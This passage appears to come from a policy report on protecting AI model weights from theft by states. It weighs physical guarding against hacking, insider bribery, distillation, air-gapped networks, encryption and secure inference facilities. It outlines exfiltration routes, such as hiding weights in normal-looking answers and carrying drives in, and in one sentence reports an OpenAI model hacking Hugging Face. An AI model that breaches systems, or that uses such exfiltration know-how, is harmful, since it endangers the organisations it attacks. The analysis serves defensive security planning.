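| Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, reported in 2026 | Some of the models' abilities | Large-scale copying from their answers |

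None of these cases seems to have involved force. IAPS reports that OpenAI did not report its breach to the authorities, because it saw no connection to a foreign government. Thiergart describes the Google engineer as walking out the front door with the documents. A search at the exit would have helped only if he was carrying them on paper or a device.

The public record is much better evidence about raids than about hacking. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer may not know that a spy has copied its weights, but it would notice an armed raid, and so would the police and probably the press. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that armed theft of weights has been rare or nonexistent, but not to conclude the same about theft over networks. The evidence about raids is also limited,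 because it comes from years when attackers had easier options.

The last case in the table shows that a rival may not need the weights. In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this on a large scale.

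Distillation may also be getting cheaper. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the security company Xint had found a flaw in an OpenAI process that let researchers move records of a model's reasoning from one model to another. RAND gave distillation scores of only 2 and 3 in 2024, though it warned that these could change quickly, and they now look too low. However, distillation only produces an imitation, so a state that wants the original model still has to steal its weights.

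Physical access is more common in data breaches generally than in the AI cases. RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 breaches reported in the United States, of which almost 12 percent (roughly 2,400) involved some physical element. A similar share, more than 11 percent, involved an organization disclosing data by accident.

RAND cautions that the source's definition of a physical element may differ from its own. A stolen laptop might count. One stolen from a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee held personal data on 17.5 million people, and data center guards couldn't have prevented that theft. The figure also covers organizations of all kinds, most of which a foreign government would have little reason to rob. It shows that taking data in person is fairly common, but it is a poor estimate of how many attempts on model weights would involve entering a building.

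### What specialists would do first

The IAPS study of data center security drew on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It puts three neglected kinds of attack first:

- side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets such as encryption keys from the signals or power use of the hardware
- tampering with chips, cables, cooling or power equipment before installation
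- moving the weights out of the data center after gaining access to them

IAPS recommends a security standard for AI data centers, public funding for research, information sharing about incidents and near misses, and a shift away from Chinese components. None of these recommendations is specifically about guards.

Guarding's absence from IAPS's list of priorities supports the skeptic less than it seems to. IAPS looked for problems that are unique to AI hardware, that take a state's abilities to exploit, or for which responsibility is spread across several companies. Guarding is an old trade that also works against ordinary criminals, and one company can take charge of it, so it could be very important and still not make the list.

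Two of the three priorities also depend partly on the building's physical security. To measure signals from a machine, an attacker usually has to get equipment close to it, though perhaps not into the same room. RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room. A wider perimeter and regular sweeps make this harder. Guards can also check deliveries against orders, which might catch a swapped part, but they can't spot a chip altered at the factory.

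*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey, gives the skeptic better evidence. It consulted more than 20 experts, 14 of whom scored possible priorities at a workshop. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage came first for importance. Hardware that protects data during use came fourth, and government-backed background checks came tenth for cost-effectiveness. Guarding sites was not in the top ten for either importance or cost-effectiveness.

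Guards are missing from both the cost-effectiveness ranking and the importance ranking. The cost-effectiveness ranking favors areas that few people already work on, so guards would do badly in it, but the importance ranking has no such adjustment. However, the participants may never have considered guards, because the paper defines AI security as the overlap between cybersecurity and AI.

The agreement between the two studies is also weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had written them, because Asher Brass-Gershovich co-wrote both. Brass-Gershovich also led RAND's study of research ideas.

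### Closing one route leaves the others

RAND's main reply to skeptics is that stopping one kind of attack does not make up for gaps elsewhere. A thief who can't hack the network may bribe an employee or send someone to the building. How much guarding the building matters depends on how well the developer has protected itself against hacking and insiders.

Suppose that a state tries three independent routes to the weights, with these invented chances of success:

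| Protection | Network | Insiders | Entering the site | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, ordinary building | 60% | 40% | 10% | 78% |
| Weak, perfectly guarded building | 60% | 40% | 0% | 76% |
| Strong, ordinary building | 5% | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| Strong, perfectly guarded building | 5% | 5% | 0% | 10% |

Perfect guarding lowers the risk by only about two percentage points at the weakly protected company, but it removes nearly half of the remaining risk at the strongly protected one. If the state tried only its best route, guards would matter only at the strongly protected company, where that route would be entering the site.

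Most developers should therefore deal with hacking and insiders first, as the skeptic argues. A company that hasn't dealt with weak passwords and stray copies of its weights gains little from armed guards. But a developer aiming for SL5 has to solve those problems anyway, and by then an ordinary guarded building may be its weakest point. RAND advises companies to finish one level before investing in the next, except for measures that take years to put in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says securing facilities would probably take years. So a developer could sensibly plan its gates and walls early and hire most of its guards later.

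### When the network is closed

Under RAND's SL5 benchmark, weights stay on a completely isolated network except when a model is in production use. This makes hacking much harder for an OC4 attacker. Gaining digital access to an isolated network scores 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, the same as an armed break-in. The comparison is rough, because the hacking scores are for an isolated network and the break-in scores are for an ordinary building. Still, isolation seems to remove most of hacking's advantage over breaking in, while bribery stays at 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

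A determined state can still get through. RAND cites a count of 17 sets of malicious software, all with suspected links to states, that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. Someone had to carry those devices in, knowingly or not. In the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear site at Natanz, the attackers reportedly set up several front companies and attacked five vendors to get one mechanic inside. Nobody stormed the site, which fits the skeptical view. But the attackers needed a person in the building, and that person had to pass the checks at the entrance.

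Isolation also makes stealing data in person more attractive. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers a thief who has taken over a server but has no access to the building, and so must send the weights out over the network, hidden in what look like normal answers. Someone on site with a storage device doesn't need to use the network or disguise the weights, so the network limit that would delay a hacker for 560 days in the earlier example wouldn't delay that person at all.

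### What encryption leaves open

Encryption does not make it safe to let a thief into the building. It protects the data on a stolen disk, but RAND warns that encryption alone cannot keep data from an attacker with physical access. The attacker may be able to plant something that steals the data after they have left, once an authorized person unlocks it.

The weights also have to be decrypted for the model to run, which can expose them to theft. Confidential computing reduces this risk by running the model in a protected area of the processor. Gekker and colleagues call it valuable but note that its designers did not build it to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries. Even advanced versions depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one could expose the weights. Keeping attackers away from the machines is therefore still worthwhile.

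### Guards and insiders

Guards can also protect against insiders, many of whom enter the building every day. They can search people as they leave, enforce the rule against phones and make sure that visitors stay with their escorts. A search at the gate can't catch an employee who sends the weights out from a desk, so these checks are most useful when the network is closed and the employee has to carry out a drive. The search may find the drive, and the fear of being searched may discourage the attempt.

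Strict checks at the door can also make it safer to give people more access inside. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, a proposal on the AI Alignment Forum, would let auditors study models in secure rooms. They would hand in their phones and belongings, staff would inspect the room for hidden devices, and armed guards would protect the room. In return, the auditors would have full access to the model, which few developers would allow over a network.

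Guards are useless against some insiders. Participants in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that recruiting informants and exploiting careless staff were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. That study concerned research ideas, which people can take out of a building in their heads, so vetting and limits on what each person knows matter far more for protecting ideas than guards do.

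Guards are also insiders. Under the earlier 1 percent assumption, a force of 49 would have a 39 percent chance of including at least one person who works for an attacker, so a large force could add to the insider risk. The best answer is to limit what any guard can do alone. A bribed guard who can open the outer gate but not the server hall removes one barrier, while one who can open every door, silence the alarms and skip the searches may be more dangerous than having no guard.

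### If AI finds the software flaws

Gekker and colleagues report that AI tools are speeding up the discovery of software flaws and shortening the time attackers need. The effect is limited for states, because RAND already gave them the highest score for finding such flaws. It matters more for professional criminals working alone, who scored 2, and amateurs, who scored 1. RAND gave both groups only a 1 for armed break-ins, so a developer facing many more of these hackers should improve its software before hiring more guards.

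Defenders can use the same tools. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an incident in which an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and a Chinese open-weight model helped contain the breach. AI can also review code and speed up repairs. But it writes a growing share of new code, about half at Google by early 2026, and Gekker and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems often produced insecure code.

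Whether attackers or defenders gain more is uncertain, but either result could eventually make guards more valuable. If attackers stay ahead, developers can't trust their software and have a strong reason to disconnect their best weights, which leaves the building and its staff as the main ways in. If defenders get ahead, hacking becomes harder and attackers have more reason to target people and buildings. The argument that guards matter little grows stronger mainly for models that stay connected while attackers are ahead. Many commercial models are probably in that position today, because customers expect to reach them over the internet at any time.

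### Data centers with few people and few connections

Engineers can also try to reduce the need for guards. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special facilities for running finished models at SL5. Engineers would strictly separate the parts of the system and connect them through data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. They would use mathematical proofs to check the rules for moving data between the parts, and would leave out any feature the site didn't need.

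RAND says that developers could build such a facility now with proven technology. This is a notable change from its 2024 view of SL5, but the new claim is narrower, since the facility would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trial projects, not for ordinary commercial service, and wants detailed design work and prototypes first.

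In a related plan, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) started with the steps a data center has to perform and removed everything unnecessary. Their design gives up networking, accepts delays and interruptions, restricts what people can bring in and keeps very few people on site. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside".

Having fewer people inside would make the guards' job easier, since there would be fewer employees to bribe and fewer visitors to escort. Most alarms stay off in a busy hall, but a hall that people enter once a week could keep its motion sensors on nearly all the time, and guards could treat any movement as an intrusion. With less to search and patrol, the site could probably manage with a smaller force, although it would still need enough people to stop whoever set off the alarm.

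The more ambitious solution is a sealed device, like the one RAND proposed in 2024, that would run a model but never release its weights. Gekker and colleagues call it a "secure weight module" and think a complete one is probably several years from production. Protection against tampering by the most capable states is still a research problem, which leading firms expect to take 18 months to four years to solve.

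Tamper-resistant enclosures for AI chips are hard to build, partly because of heat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that much of the research on tamper-resistant hardware concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards, while AI chips use hundreds of watts. An enclosure has to release that heat without giving an attacker access. It could respond to tampering by erasing the weights and keys, but then a false alarm could shut down the model.

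Some companies are building the weights into the chip. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips from Taalas that each run a single model, at roughly ten times the speed of the usual processors. Thieves would have no ordinary file to copy from such a chip, but they could carry away the chip itself, which would be a working copy of the model. The manufacturer would need the weights to make the chip, so its factory would need protection too.

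None of these designs removes the need to control who enters. RAND's 2024 scores for defeating physical hardware security, which assume the target has such protection, are 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. A top-priority operation (OC5) would therefore have a 40 to 60 percent chance of success, and a thief who took the device away could work on it without time pressure. Guards can stop people from removing the device and limit how long anyone spends alone with it.

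Someone also has to check how the hardware is installed, because a data diode protects nothing if a technician runs an ordinary cable around it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that lets parties who don't trust each other's hardware check how the others use their AI chips. It still treats guarding, access controls and inspection as prerequisites, because people have to confirm that the devices are wired and installed correctly. They don't have to examine the inside of each chip, which makes the task realistic for a trained inspection team.

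These designs also mainly protect finished models, because researchers who are still training a model would find it hard to accept fixed software and a nearly empty building. A developer could run its best model in one of RAND's secure facilities and still have the weights stolen from the site where it was trained. It would do better to move some of the guards the secure facility no longer needs to the training site than to dismiss them.
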